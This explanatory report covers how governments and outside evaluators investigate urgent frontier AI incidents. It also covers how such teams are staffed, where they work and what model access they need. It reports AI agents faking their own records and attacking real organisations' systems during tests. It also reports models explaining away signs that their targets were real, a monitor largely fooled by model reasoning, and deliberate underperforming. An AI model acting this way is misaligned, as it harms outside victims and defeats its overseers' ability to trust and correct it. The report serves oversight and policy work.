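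The extra data changed the findings. The team learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully faked parts of their own records, in at least 96 transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this. The team also concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on their search for the answers.

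Many transcripts were too long for a person to read, so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol search them for 12 kinds of behaviour, and team members read selected passages themselves. The team took a while to notice some of the model's mistakes and ran out of time to read some of its results. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the team. The team could not question the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it. They may also have missed conversations on other services and changes agents had made to the records.

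OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the team's report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR also admits that its wish to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected some drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, but the admission shows that an evaluator can depend on a developer even when the developer doesn't pay it.

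### Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the fast review that followed. On 23 July the company stopped all cyber tests and began searching the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. It notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations on 27 July, and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed anything, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

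Irregular had built the tests, and Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation but stopped after concluding that its target was real.

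Anthropic and Irregular, whose misunderstanding had caused the problem, were also the first to investigate it, in a joint review. They could start at once because Anthropic had kept the records and both companies knew how the tests worked. But the AI agents Anthropic used to search for the relevant records missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these tests in August while collecting transcripts for METR. They included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

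The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. Anthropic says this search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is much better evidence than the first search provided, but it depends on Claude's judgement of what is serious. In a separate experiment, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

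Anthropic also had to revise its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a problem with its models' alignment, meaning how well they follow their developers' intentions, and noted that its newest model had stopped by itself. The later assessment found that the models had acted recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The newest model may have stopped only by chance, since it continued its attack in most of the reruns. Anthropic's model cards had reported milder forms of this behaviour, but nothing in its pre-release tests had led it to expect anything so severe.

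Anthropic has since agreed to an investigation by METR on broader terms than OpenAI's. It will last at least eight weeks and cover all four incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's employees can share confidential information with it.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the incidents a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, because the same partner built all four tests. Anthropic now requires partners to meet security standards before they test unreleased models without safeguards. Another evaluator, METR (2026), searched its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders, although human attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March.

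### Should companies investigate themselves?

The best argument for company-led assessment is speed. Anthropic found three incidents in a day, while METR's team at OpenAI needed three visits just to get a nearly complete set of records. The team couldn't retrieve data itself and had to interview OpenAI researchers to understand how they had selected it. An outsider without the company's help would have been even slower. In an emergency, the developer will nearly always have to do the first few days of work.

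The companies also disclosed facts that made them look bad. Anthropic reported break-ins that the victims it reached had not noticed, then corrected its count and explanation. OpenAI published the dates of the warnings it had missed. It also paused some of its training, at considerable cost.

Still, several of the early mistakes suited the company that made them. OpenAI's staff let a suspicious test continue, and Anthropic at first blamed a faulty set-up rather than its models. These may well have been honest mistakes made in a hurry, but a company that wants to keep its tests running and its models on sale has less reason to look beyond a convenient explanation. It can also choose what outsiders investigate, as OpenAI did when it kept its own response to the incident out of METR's scope.

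OpenAI's main remedy is to set clearer rules on when staff must report a problem, which teams must respond and who can stop or restart a test. These rules directly address the failure in May and June, because reporting no longer depends on one team guessing that another needs to know. They don't reduce the conflict of interest, since everyone who applies them works for OpenAI.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading companies, and named METR as a suitable one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports giving such evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Evaluators could then find missing records without waiting for the company to offer them, and would already know its systems when something went wrong.

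Outside evaluators would need more than access to be independent. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, can investigate a plane crash without the airline's consent and publish its own conclusions. An evaluator working inside OpenAI in May might have spotted the message board, but without a right to warn anyone outside the company, they could only have reported it to OpenAI's managers.

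## Which experts are needed, and how are they recruited?

Outsiders with full access to a company's systems can still miss a dangerous capability if none of them knows the relevant field. Hardly anyone understands virology, hacking and language models well enough to investigate alone, so the work needs a team, though it can be small. A New York Times report from May 2026, carried by The Indian Express, describes four AISI experts getting a chatbot to produce step-by-step instructions for making anthrax. Getting the instructions took skill with chatbots, but a team would also need a bacteriologist to judge whether they would work.

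### Who does what

The team's lead sets the question, decides when to stop and takes the answer to whoever will act on it. A lead who cannot pause a test or call an executive out of a meeting may finish the work on time and then wait while others argue about how to respond. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has two heads of equal rank. According to its June 2026 job advertisement, *Director AISI*, the chief research officer leads on science, and the director leads on policy, national security and operations. This may suit a large institute, but in a three-day assessment one of them would need the authority to make the final decision.

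Test engineers connect the model to its tools, run each task many times and keep the records. Without them, testers type prompts into a chat window and mostly remember the ones that worked.

Elicitation specialists draw out the model's best performance. When a chatbot refused to discuss anthrax, AISI's experts used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. A team without this skill may take the first refusal as proof that the model is harmless.

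An expert in the suspected harm judges whether the model's output would work and whether it would help someone who didn't already know how to cause that harm. Without one, a team can mistake plausible but wrong output for a weapon recipe, or overlook the one correct step that matters. The expertise has to be quite specific. Job advertisements from the AI Security Institute in May 2026 show that its chemical and biological team has both virologists and bacteriologists, along with behavioural scientists and biosecurity experts.

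The statistician works out how many attempts the team needs and which conclusions the results support. Suppose a model succeeds at a task one time in ten, and attempts are independent. A team that tries 20 times has a 12% chance of seeing no successes, and might then wrongly conclude that the model can't do the task. An attacker who tries 50 times is almost certain to succeed at least once.

The security officer decides who may see the results and where the team keeps them. Without one, somebody may leave a working exploit in a shared folder, or the testers may be so afraid of a leak that they don't tell the people who could fix the problem.

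Finally, the team needs someone to write for the decision-maker. A minister who reads only that "the model succeeded" won't learn how often it failed or how much expert help it needed.

One person can do two of these jobs, and in a small team someone usually will. The lead could write the briefing, for instance. But a tester who has spent two days getting a model to produce an answer is not the best person to judge how much the answer matters.

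### Two invented teams

Suppose a bank reports that a newly released model took over a copy of its payment network with almost no human help. Separately, a university reports that a model correctly worked out why a student's attempts to grow a virus kept failing. A different team assesses each report, and each has three days to do it.

| Role | Team for the bank report | Team for the virus report |
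|---|---|---|
| Lead | One | One |
| Test engineers | Two, who build a cyber range resembling the bank's network | One |
| Elicitation specialist | One | One |
| Experts in the harm | An exploit developer and a defender of bank networks | Two virologists who have grown related viruses, and a biosecurity specialist |
| Statistician | One, part-time | One, part-time |
| Security officer | One, part-time | One, full-time |
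| Writer | One, part-time | One, part-time |

Each team has nine people. The lead, the elicitation specialist, the statistician, the security officer and the writer could work on either case, but not on both if the reports arrived in the same week. An organisation that plans to share these five people between the teams needs substitutes for them.

The bank team has more engineers because a computer can check most of its results, such as whether the model took over the simulated network. The virus team can't safely run an equivalent experiment in three days, so it relies on its virologists' judgement. It has two virologists so that the lead can see when they disagree. Its security officer works full-time because a good protocol for growing a dangerous virus stays dangerous, whereas an exploit loses much of its value once the bank has repaired the flaw.

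The hardest person to find is probably a virologist who has worked with the relevant family of viruses, has a security clearance and is available at short notice. Exploit developers are scarce too, but security companies and intelligence agencies employ many of them. Elicitation specialists have to keep practising because each new generation of models behaves differently. The AI Security Institute advertised for a *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, with a closing date of 6 September 2026, and for its *Misuse Red Team*, with a closing date of 30 September.

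### How large are AISI and CAISI?

AISI had about 200 staff in June 2026, more than 100 of them in technical jobs, according to the advertisement for a director. The Indian Express had reported roughly 100 employees a month earlier, but that figure probably counts only technical staff.

In November 2026 ABC News reported that CAISI's $10 million was about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget. UK figures are consistent with this. The AI Security Institute's *About* page put its funding at £66 million per financial year. DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*, an October 2025 press release from AISI's parent ministry, allocated it £240 million for the spending period ending in 2029/30, or about £60 million a year over four years. The Indian Express makes AISI look nearly 50 times better funded than CAISI because it compares £360 million, which must cover several years,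 with about $10 million for one year.

In October 2026 the British government promised AISI an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Together with the £240 million, this makes £360 million. The match with the figure in the earlier report seems to be a coincidence, because that report came out five months before the promise. If the government spread both sums evenly over the same four years, AISI would have £90 million a year.

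ABC News calls CAISI "tiny" but gives no headcount. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including overheads, CAISI's entire annual budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The free computing credits that METR used in six days at OpenAI were worth 4% of that budget.

Most technical offers from the AI Security Institute (AISI) are between £65,000 and £145,000, and much of this is an allowance on top of an ordinary civil service salary. At one level in AISI's *Research Scientist* advertisement, the base salary is £42,495 and the allowance is between £42,505 and £52,505. AISI also pays a pension contribution worth 28.97% of the base salary.

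AI companies pay far more than AISI. The Indian Express reports that many AISI staff gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars for what some call a "tour of duty" in government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with attracting top technical people despite the lower pay, and warn it not to overstretch them.

AISI recruits from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. In mid-2026 its leaders included a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and people who had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. CAISI is staffed by scientists and engineers, according to *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*, a Reuters report published by CNA.

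### How do they recruit, and how long does it take?

British civil service jobs normally go to the winner of a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, can by law make exceptions when the needs of the service justify them. Its *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that AISI can fill some posts without a competition. AISI's parent ministry argued that the institute had to start work quickly and that nobody elsewhere in government had the necessary skills.

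The commission piloted "class approvals", which cover a small number of appointments to a certain type of role, after AISI approached it in 2024. In return, AISI must give candidates technical and behavioural interviews and report on how it uses the exception. The commission has since increased AISI's allowance and extended the approach to other organisations.

According to the commission, the people the AI Security Institute (AISI) wants are used to starting a job about a week after applying, but the commission doesn't say that AISI hires this quickly. AISI's *Careers* page lists one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews for technical posts, which would be hard to fit into a week.

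AISI also takes people on loan from other employers (secondment) and on consulting contracts. In the United States, CAISI can borrow staff from other agencies, and the US Tech Force brings technology specialists into government for limited terms. The times in this table are rough estimates that assume nothing has been arranged in advance.

| Route | Length of stay | Time before the person can start |
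|---|---|---|
| AISI appointment without open competition | A fixed period | A week at best, more likely several, plus any vetting |
| Secondment or loan from another agency | As agreed with the employer | Days if the employer agrees and the person has clearance, otherwise weeks |
| Temporary or consulting contract | Six months in one AISI advertisement | One to several weeks, plus any vetting |
| US Tech Force | A limited term | Probably months |

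A short contract is useful for a particular study, but the expert may leave just after learning the job. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, another AISI advertisement, specifies at least four days a week for at least 24 months.

Executive Order 14409 told the federal personnel office to expand the Tech Force's routes for hiring cybersecurity specialists by 1 August 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). That deadline fell a month after Fable 5 went back on sale, too late to help with that case. The instruction also would not have helped with a biological case, because it concerned only cybersecurity specialists.

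Security clearance can take much longer than hiring. AISI can employ people of almost any nationality in technical roles, and some roles need no vetting. But in May 2026 it reserved two engineering posts in its chemical and biological team for British nationals. Xander Davies, an American who leads an AISI red team, could not take either post unless he also held British citizenship. Both posts required a clearance called SC and might also require Developed Vetting (DV), which allows access to more sensitive material. According to the advertisements, applicants should normally have lived in the UK for five years for SC and around ten for DV, although AISI's careers page gives two years or more for SC. The checks themselves can take weeks for SC and months for DV.

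A government can't do much of this after a report arrives. If CAISI had started recruiting a specialist on the day the Fable 5 controls began, that person might well have missed the whole review. The practical solution is to keep a list of cleared specialists whose employers have agreed to release them at short notice, with at least two names for each scarce role. The NSA and the national laboratories are good places to look because many of their specialists already have clearance. Uncleared testers can still do much of the elicitation and leave the comparison with classified information to a cleared colleague.

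### Conflicts of interest

The people who know a company's models best have often worked there, own its shares or hope to work there. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined the institute. The sale was expensive for him, because Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion in early 2023 to a possible $900 billion in 2026. Selling shares removes the financial interest, but a tester may still feel loyal to former colleagues, or resent them.

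Testers who used to work for the company being assessed should be allowed to explain the system and help with elicitation, but someone else should judge the findings. If a government barred these testers entirely, it might exclude the only person on the team who understands how the model works. The team should also tell the decision-maker about the connection at the start. Officials reportedly distrusted Katie Moussouris's review of Fable 5 partly because Anthropic had chosen her.

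Conflicts of interest are harder to manage when they come from a tester's next job than from the previous one. People on fixed-term appointments know they will soon need another employer, and AI companies pay best. The exception that helps AISI hire quickly therefore also brings in people with a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they test.

Britain has rules on the jobs that ministers and officials take after leaving government. Rishi Sunak, who set up AISI as prime minister, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* noted that he had made many decisions affecting the technology and AI sectors. In November 2026 the Civil Service Commission published a review that recommended ways to modernise the rules for senior civil servants, diplomats and special advisers. Many of the people who test models are probably more junior,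 but they know more than a former minister about how to get past a company's safeguards or pass the government's tests.

### CAISI's directors in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned about his work for Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites the Post as reporting that the White House acted after realising Burns had worked at Anthropic.

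In the Commerce Department's blander account, reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), Burns was still going through the formalities of joining when the department decided to move in a different direction and picked Chris Fall. Hindustan Times reports a third version, in which the White House abruptly asked Burns to resign and some officials thought the feud with Anthropic was the reason.

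These accounts agree on most of the events, since a director in his first week may well still be completing paperwork, but they differ on who made the decision and why. A feud would explain why the department changed its mind so late, which the department's own account doesn't. But the evidence for the feud comes from anonymous sources, and it is odd that the White House learned so late about a job that any background check would have found. If the Post is right, the two offices had hardly discussed the appointment.

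Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and came from the Commerce Department, so he had no comparable link to Anthropic. He led CAISI during the Fable 5 review and resigned in July, about three weeks after it ended. The Commerce Department gave Reuters no reason. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, cites an official who said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary. But in April the department had announced Fall as the centre's "next Director" without calling him interim. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director while he looked for a permanent replacement, and CAISI still didn't have one in November.

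AISI has also lost senior people. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, gave up her full-time role at the end of September because of personal circumstances and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI's careers page describes Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were the directors by the end of November, when they published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). With about 200 staff, AISI can probably cope with such changes more easily than CAISI.

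CAISI may also find it harder to attract good candidates now, because many of the people best qualified to lead it have worked for a leading AI company and know what happened to Burns.

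## Who has to work on site, and who can work remotely?

The experts on a team are unlikely to live near one another. The virologist may be in Edinburgh, the exploit developer at an intelligence agency in Maryland and the engineer who knows the model in San Francisco. If they all have to travel, a three-day assessment may lose a day before anyone runs a test.

On-site work doesn't have to happen at the developer's office. Anthropic's engineers went to Washington to go through Fable 5's behaviour with government specialists, and OpenAI sent experts there to answer questions about GPT-5.6. Both companies could presumably leave the models on their own servers, so their staff travelled mainly to talk in person.

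### What ties a task to a place?

Classified material has the strictest rules. A chemist who needs secret research to judge a model's recipe for a nerve agent has to read that research in an approved room. But if she works at a national laboratory, there may be an approved room in her building, and she can work there while the rest of the team is elsewhere.

Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are also closely guarded, because anyone who copies them can run the model without its safeguards. Most tests don't require access to the weights, since a tester can send prompts and receive answers while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Testers usually have to visit when they need something the developer won't send out, such as an unreleased model's unedited reasoning. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to examine some of OpenAI's models for six weeks from early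 December 2026. Its staff will work at OpenAI on devices the company supplies, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Requiring testers to work on site is more a security decision than a technical necessity, since a developer could offer the same access over a secure connection if it trusted them.

Laboratory work has to happen where the equipment is, but few rapid assessments can include it because growing viruses takes too long. If the team does need an experiment, a scientist who already works in a suitable laboratory can do it there.

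The best reason to have people work on site is that they can discuss problems quickly. In 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The testers found two security flaws but at first thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The team included experts in both cybersecurity and AI agents, and someone who knew only one of these fields might have stopped at the first conclusion. OpenAI doesn't say whether the testers shared a room, but this kind of work is probably faster when they do, because each failed attempt affects what they try next.

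### What can people do remotely?

Running tests through an interface is the easiest job to do remotely. AISI does its testing in London, though many of the models come from American companies. The Indian Express reports that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and that it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. AISI may have had access before the announcement, and the newspaper doesn't say whether any of its staff travelled to California. Still, distance seems to be a small obstacle when the developer cooperates. The time difference can even help, since a team in London can test a model overnight for San Francisco.

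Working remotely can also improve grading, because two virologists who mark the same 40 answers in different cities can't easily influence each other. Each needs the prompts, the full answers and a scoring guide, but should not see the other's marks until both have finished.

Log review can in principle be done remotely, but developers may not want the logs to leave the building. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who used AI to search transcripts at OpenAI's offices, later wrote that the AI's results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Ten trusted readers working remotely could have checked many more passages by hand if OpenAI had been willing to send them the transcripts.

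A specialist can answer a narrow question by phone. A virologist may take ten minutes to say whether a change to the growth medium would solve the student's problem, but judging whether the model is dangerous would take days and require the whole file. However, the people on site choose the narrow questions, and if none of them knows any virology, they may overlook the one answer they should have asked about. The virologist should therefore also see a random, unfiltered sample of the model's answers.

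It is hard to say how much remote testers miss, because published accounts of urgent AI assessments mostly describe the people who travelled and rarely mention anyone who helped remotely.

### Reachback in nuclear emergencies

American nuclear responders have much more experience of dividing work this way. The Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST) handles radiological and nuclear emergencies for the National Nuclear Security Administration. Most of its members have other government jobs, as scientists, federal law enforcement officers or regulators, and leave them temporarily when NEST needs them, according to WGCU (2024), a public radio station. A small team goes to the scene, while specialists at the national laboratories provide remote support, called reachback.

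If police find a metal container giving off radiation at a highway rest stop, the nearest NEST regional team goes first. NEST keeps such teams at 12 national laboratories, according to NNSA's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST)*. An August briefing by the Nuclear Emergency Support Team (2026) says they are ready to deploy within two hours of a call during working hours and within four hours at other times. These figures are NEST's own and don't include travel time.

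The team measures the radiation and tries to identify the material. It can send the measurements to laboratory scientists, who may recognise something the team at the rest stop doesn't. Meanwhile, another group of specialists can calculate where the wind would carry any leak. In 2017 this group used weather patterns and other data to name Russia as the likely source of radioactive ruthenium detected across Europe and Asia.

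If the regional team can't cope, more people follow in stages. Wisconsin Emergency Management's *Federal Response Assets* (2017), an older guide for one state, says the first part of the larger federal monitoring team takes off within four hours.

Reachback depends on preparation. The Department of Energy's order *Nuclear Emergency Support Team Capabilities* (2026), approved on 5 August, requires laboratories to choose and train their responders in advance. Laboratories run by contractors must be able to receive a call at any hour, and contractors' staff who may handle classified material need the right clearance beforehand. The department must provide classified data, voice and video links that work at fixed sites and in the field. Managers are supposed to give staff credit for NEST work in their performance reviews, which matters when the work takes people away from their main jobs.

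One director commands the whole operation. If lives or national security require an immediate decision, the director can depart from the usual rules but must explain why in writing within 24 hours. The Deputy Secretary of Energy settles any remaining deadlock.

The TRAINS Taskforce could copy most of this, starting with round-the-clock duty, which NIST's announcement doesn't mention. Its ten national laboratories are in eight states, from Brookhaven in New York to Lawrence Livermore in California.

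The comparison fails in several ways, some of which make the AI team's job easier. Somebody has to carry a detector to the container, but a model can run in many places at once, so AISI, CAISI and the developer could all test it on the same afternoon and check one another's results. They would first have to agree on the exact version and settings. If AISI's copy had weaker filters than CAISI's, their results might differ for that reason alone.

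Assessing a model is harder in other ways too. A model on sale stays in use during the tests unless someone restricts it, whereas police can close a rest stop. Radiation from a container can show fairly conclusively what is inside, but no instrument measures how much a chatbot would help a novice grow a virus, and two remote specialists may read the same answer and disagree.

The biggest difference between nuclear operations and AI testing is who controls the site. In an operation involving nuclear material, the senior official on the scene can declare a security area on land that the federal government doesn't own. AI testers enter a developer's office as guests of the company they are investigating. Their hardest task may be getting the information that remote specialists need.

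### The tests of Mythos on sensitive US systems

Testers also work at a different site when they want to know what a model can do to a particular network. An anonymous US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies jointly tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems as part of Project Glasswing. The model identified vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time.

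This account is more cautious than Senator Warner's second-hand claim of a near-total break-in, which he also made at a Senate hearing on 11 June. It is also more precise, since finding a flaw is often much easier than using it to break in. But neither version comes with technical evidence, and both the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

The agencies probably ran the tests in an environment they controlled, because they could hardly have connected secret networks to an ordinary commercial service over the internet. AP doesn't report where the testers worked or whether Anthropic's engineers could see the systems. If the engineers couldn't, the people who understood the networks and the people who understood the model would each have had to work without some of the information they needed. A company engineer with the right clearance could have sat with both groups. Developers who expect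 to take part in such tests should have a few engineers with clearance ready.

### Evaluators inside companies

Testers who already work at the developer's office don't have to travel when a report arrives. They have passes and laptops, and they know whom to ask. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He wrote that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) includes the idea among five principles for legislation.

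Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. SecureBio is reviewing only one chapter of a risk report. If someone suspected that a Claude model could help make a biological weapon, the biology specialists at SecureBio would therefore have less access than METR's staff. METR's staff would need permission to share their findings with SecureBio, and they should get it before an emergency.

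OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

But people who share an office can't always talk freely. Apollo's team may speak only to employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that none of the four organisations could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that conversations with staff "help you find your blind spots".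 OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Von Arx's objection is especially serious for urgent work. Evaluators who may only talk to a list of approved contacts lose much of the advantage of being in the building. An evaluator free to talk to anyone might have heard about the agents' message board over lunch, but one restricted to the list would have had to know whom to ask before knowing there was a problem.

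The programme also differs in purpose from Amodei's proposal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Each project has an agreed scope, and Transluce has to ask OpenAI for any further access. Evaluators halfway through a six-week study would therefore need OpenAI's agreement to switch to investigating a new report.

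The companies have reason to be cautious, because evaluators could carry trade secrets to a competitor. One idea under discussion, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, is for the companies' employees to watch the evaluators work. Another is to bar evaluators from working at two companies at the same time. If that rule applied to whole organisations, METR could not keep its projects at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Even if it applied only to individuals, it would be awkward in an emergency. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on others, and the person who understands it best could not go to the other companies to help.

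### How nationality rules can break up a team

A team can lose members overnight because of their nationality. The directive of 12 June barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own employees. Suppose a Canadian engineer had built the safeguard that Amazon's researchers got past. She could no longer have used Fable 5 to reproduce the fault or test a repair, although she might have understood the fault better than anyone in the US government. Anthropic didn't say in its statement how many of its staff the order affected.

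Remote work can't solve this problem, because the order covered foreigners everywhere and any use abroad. On its face, that included AISI's British testers in London and even their American colleague, Xander Davies. AISI was an obvious place to ask for help because it had broken Fable 5's safeguards before, but the US government would have had to license that help first.

Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again after two weeks, but he could have exempted a named repair team from the start. The best argument against an exemption is that a foreign employee might pass secrets to another government, which was close to the concern in his letter. A short exemption for a few people, with a record of what they did, would have carried little extra risk, because these employees had been working with the models until that afternoon and locking them out did not remove what they already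 knew.

A standing list of specialists should therefore record citizenship as well as clearance, with a substitute for anyone whom a likely order would exclude.

### One workable arrangement

The following arrangement is an inference from these cases, and no government or company has announced it as a procedure. It has a small core on site, named specialists on call, one shared record of the evidence and a rule for settling disagreements. For the nine-person team that investigated the invented report about a virus, it might look like this:

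| Team member | Place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | On site | Can settle problems with the developer in person |
| Elicitation specialist and test engineer | On site | Change the tests together after each result |
| Security officer | On site | Controls who sees the most hazardous answers |
| Two virologists | At their own laboratories | Grade the answers separately |
| Biosecurity specialist | In a secure room elsewhere | Compares the answers with classified research |
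| Statistician and writer | Anywhere with a secure connection | Work from the shared record |

"On site" means wherever the developer's engineers are, whether in their own office or a meeting room in Washington. The team that investigated the bank report would also need its exploit developer on site, because that person would be redesigning the attack as it progressed.

As in NEST, the cleared specialists on call also need a secure connection set up before an emergency. A drill every few months would show whether they answer when called.

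The shared record should contain every attempt, with the model version, settings, prompt, full answer and tester's name. Anyone on the team can add to it, but nobody can delete anything. It should also list the material the developer holds but hasn't shared. METR's team at OpenAI learned only on its second visit that most of the relevant activity was missing from its transcripts, and such a list might have revealed the gap on the first day. NEST has a comparable tool, NEST.net, which combines different types of data and media for its teams. In January 2025 its developers were working on a classified version, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2025). Because one theft could expose the whole record, the most hazardous answers should be in a restricted section.

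If two experts disagree about a result and a quick test could settle it, the lead should order the test. Otherwise, the lead should include both opinions in the finding. The lead shouldn't force a compromise, because the official who reads the finding needs to know if, for example, a virologist thought the model's recipe would work.

A dispute about access needs a different rule, because the developer can win by waiting. Transluce can take such disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A team doing an urgent assessment would need an answer within an hour or two, and its final appeal should be to someone outside the company.

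Government agencies also need someone to settle disagreements between them, since Fable 5 had to wait for several agency heads to agree. A single director, as in NEST, would decide faster, but could also make a bad decision faster. Requiring a written explanation of unusual decisions within 24 hours, as NEST does, would at least give others a chance to correct a bad one.

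## What access to the model and its developers do testers need?

Before a team can start, its lead has to agree with the developer on specifically what the testers will get, because "access" can mean different things. A team may have a version of the model without safeguards but no information about how the developer trained it, or extensive documentation but only the public chatbot to test.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have to test it.

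### The three parts and the three levels

Access to the model ranges from none before release to "white-box" access, which lets testers read and change the model's internal calculations. With "black-box" access, testers send prompts and read the answers, but the developer may also provide records of the model's reasoning, a version that doesn't refuse requests, and a way to turn the classifiers on and off. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of the internals and the ability to train the model further.

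The information part of access covers training data, the set-up that customers use, the developer's own test results and its safeguards. The developer can disclose a little or a lot about each. For test results, it can give anything from a yes-or-no assurance to full reports and transcripts.

Charnock and colleagues combine the parts into three access levels (AL):

| Level | What testers get | A wrong conclusion it can prevent |
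|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, including versions with fewer safeguards; the model's standing instructions; an outline of its training topics | The model can't do the task, when in fact it was refusing |
| AL2 | AL1 plus further training, the probabilities behind the model's answers, classifier responses and the developer's test methods | The model never gives the dangerous answer, when in fact it gives it rarely |
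| AL3 | AL2 plus white-box access, full internal test reports and details of the training data | The model did its best, when in fact it was deliberately underperforming |

The probabilities in AL2 help testers assess dangerous answers that a model rarely gives. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of naming the crucial step in growing a virus. Testers who ask 100 times have a 90% chance of never seeing it. If they can read the probability the model gives to each possible next word, they can calculate how likely that step is. But they need to know the answer first, and the calculation covers only the wording they check, so it can understate the danger.

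AL3 is the most experimental level. Researchers have used white-box methods to find hidden behaviour in open-weight models, but in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried them on a closed model. OpenAI's choice of Goodfire for its November programme may be a sign that companies are becoming more willing to allow this.

All three levels assume at least 20 business days, a period taken from the EU's Code of Practice. A three-day assessment would fall short of even AL1, so a team with so little time will find the three separate parts more useful than the levels. Charnock and colleagues point out that extra documents are less useful when nobody has time to read them, whereas probabilities give a firmer result from fewer attempts. With three days, the lead should usually ask for deeper access to the model before more documents.

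### What testers miss with the public version

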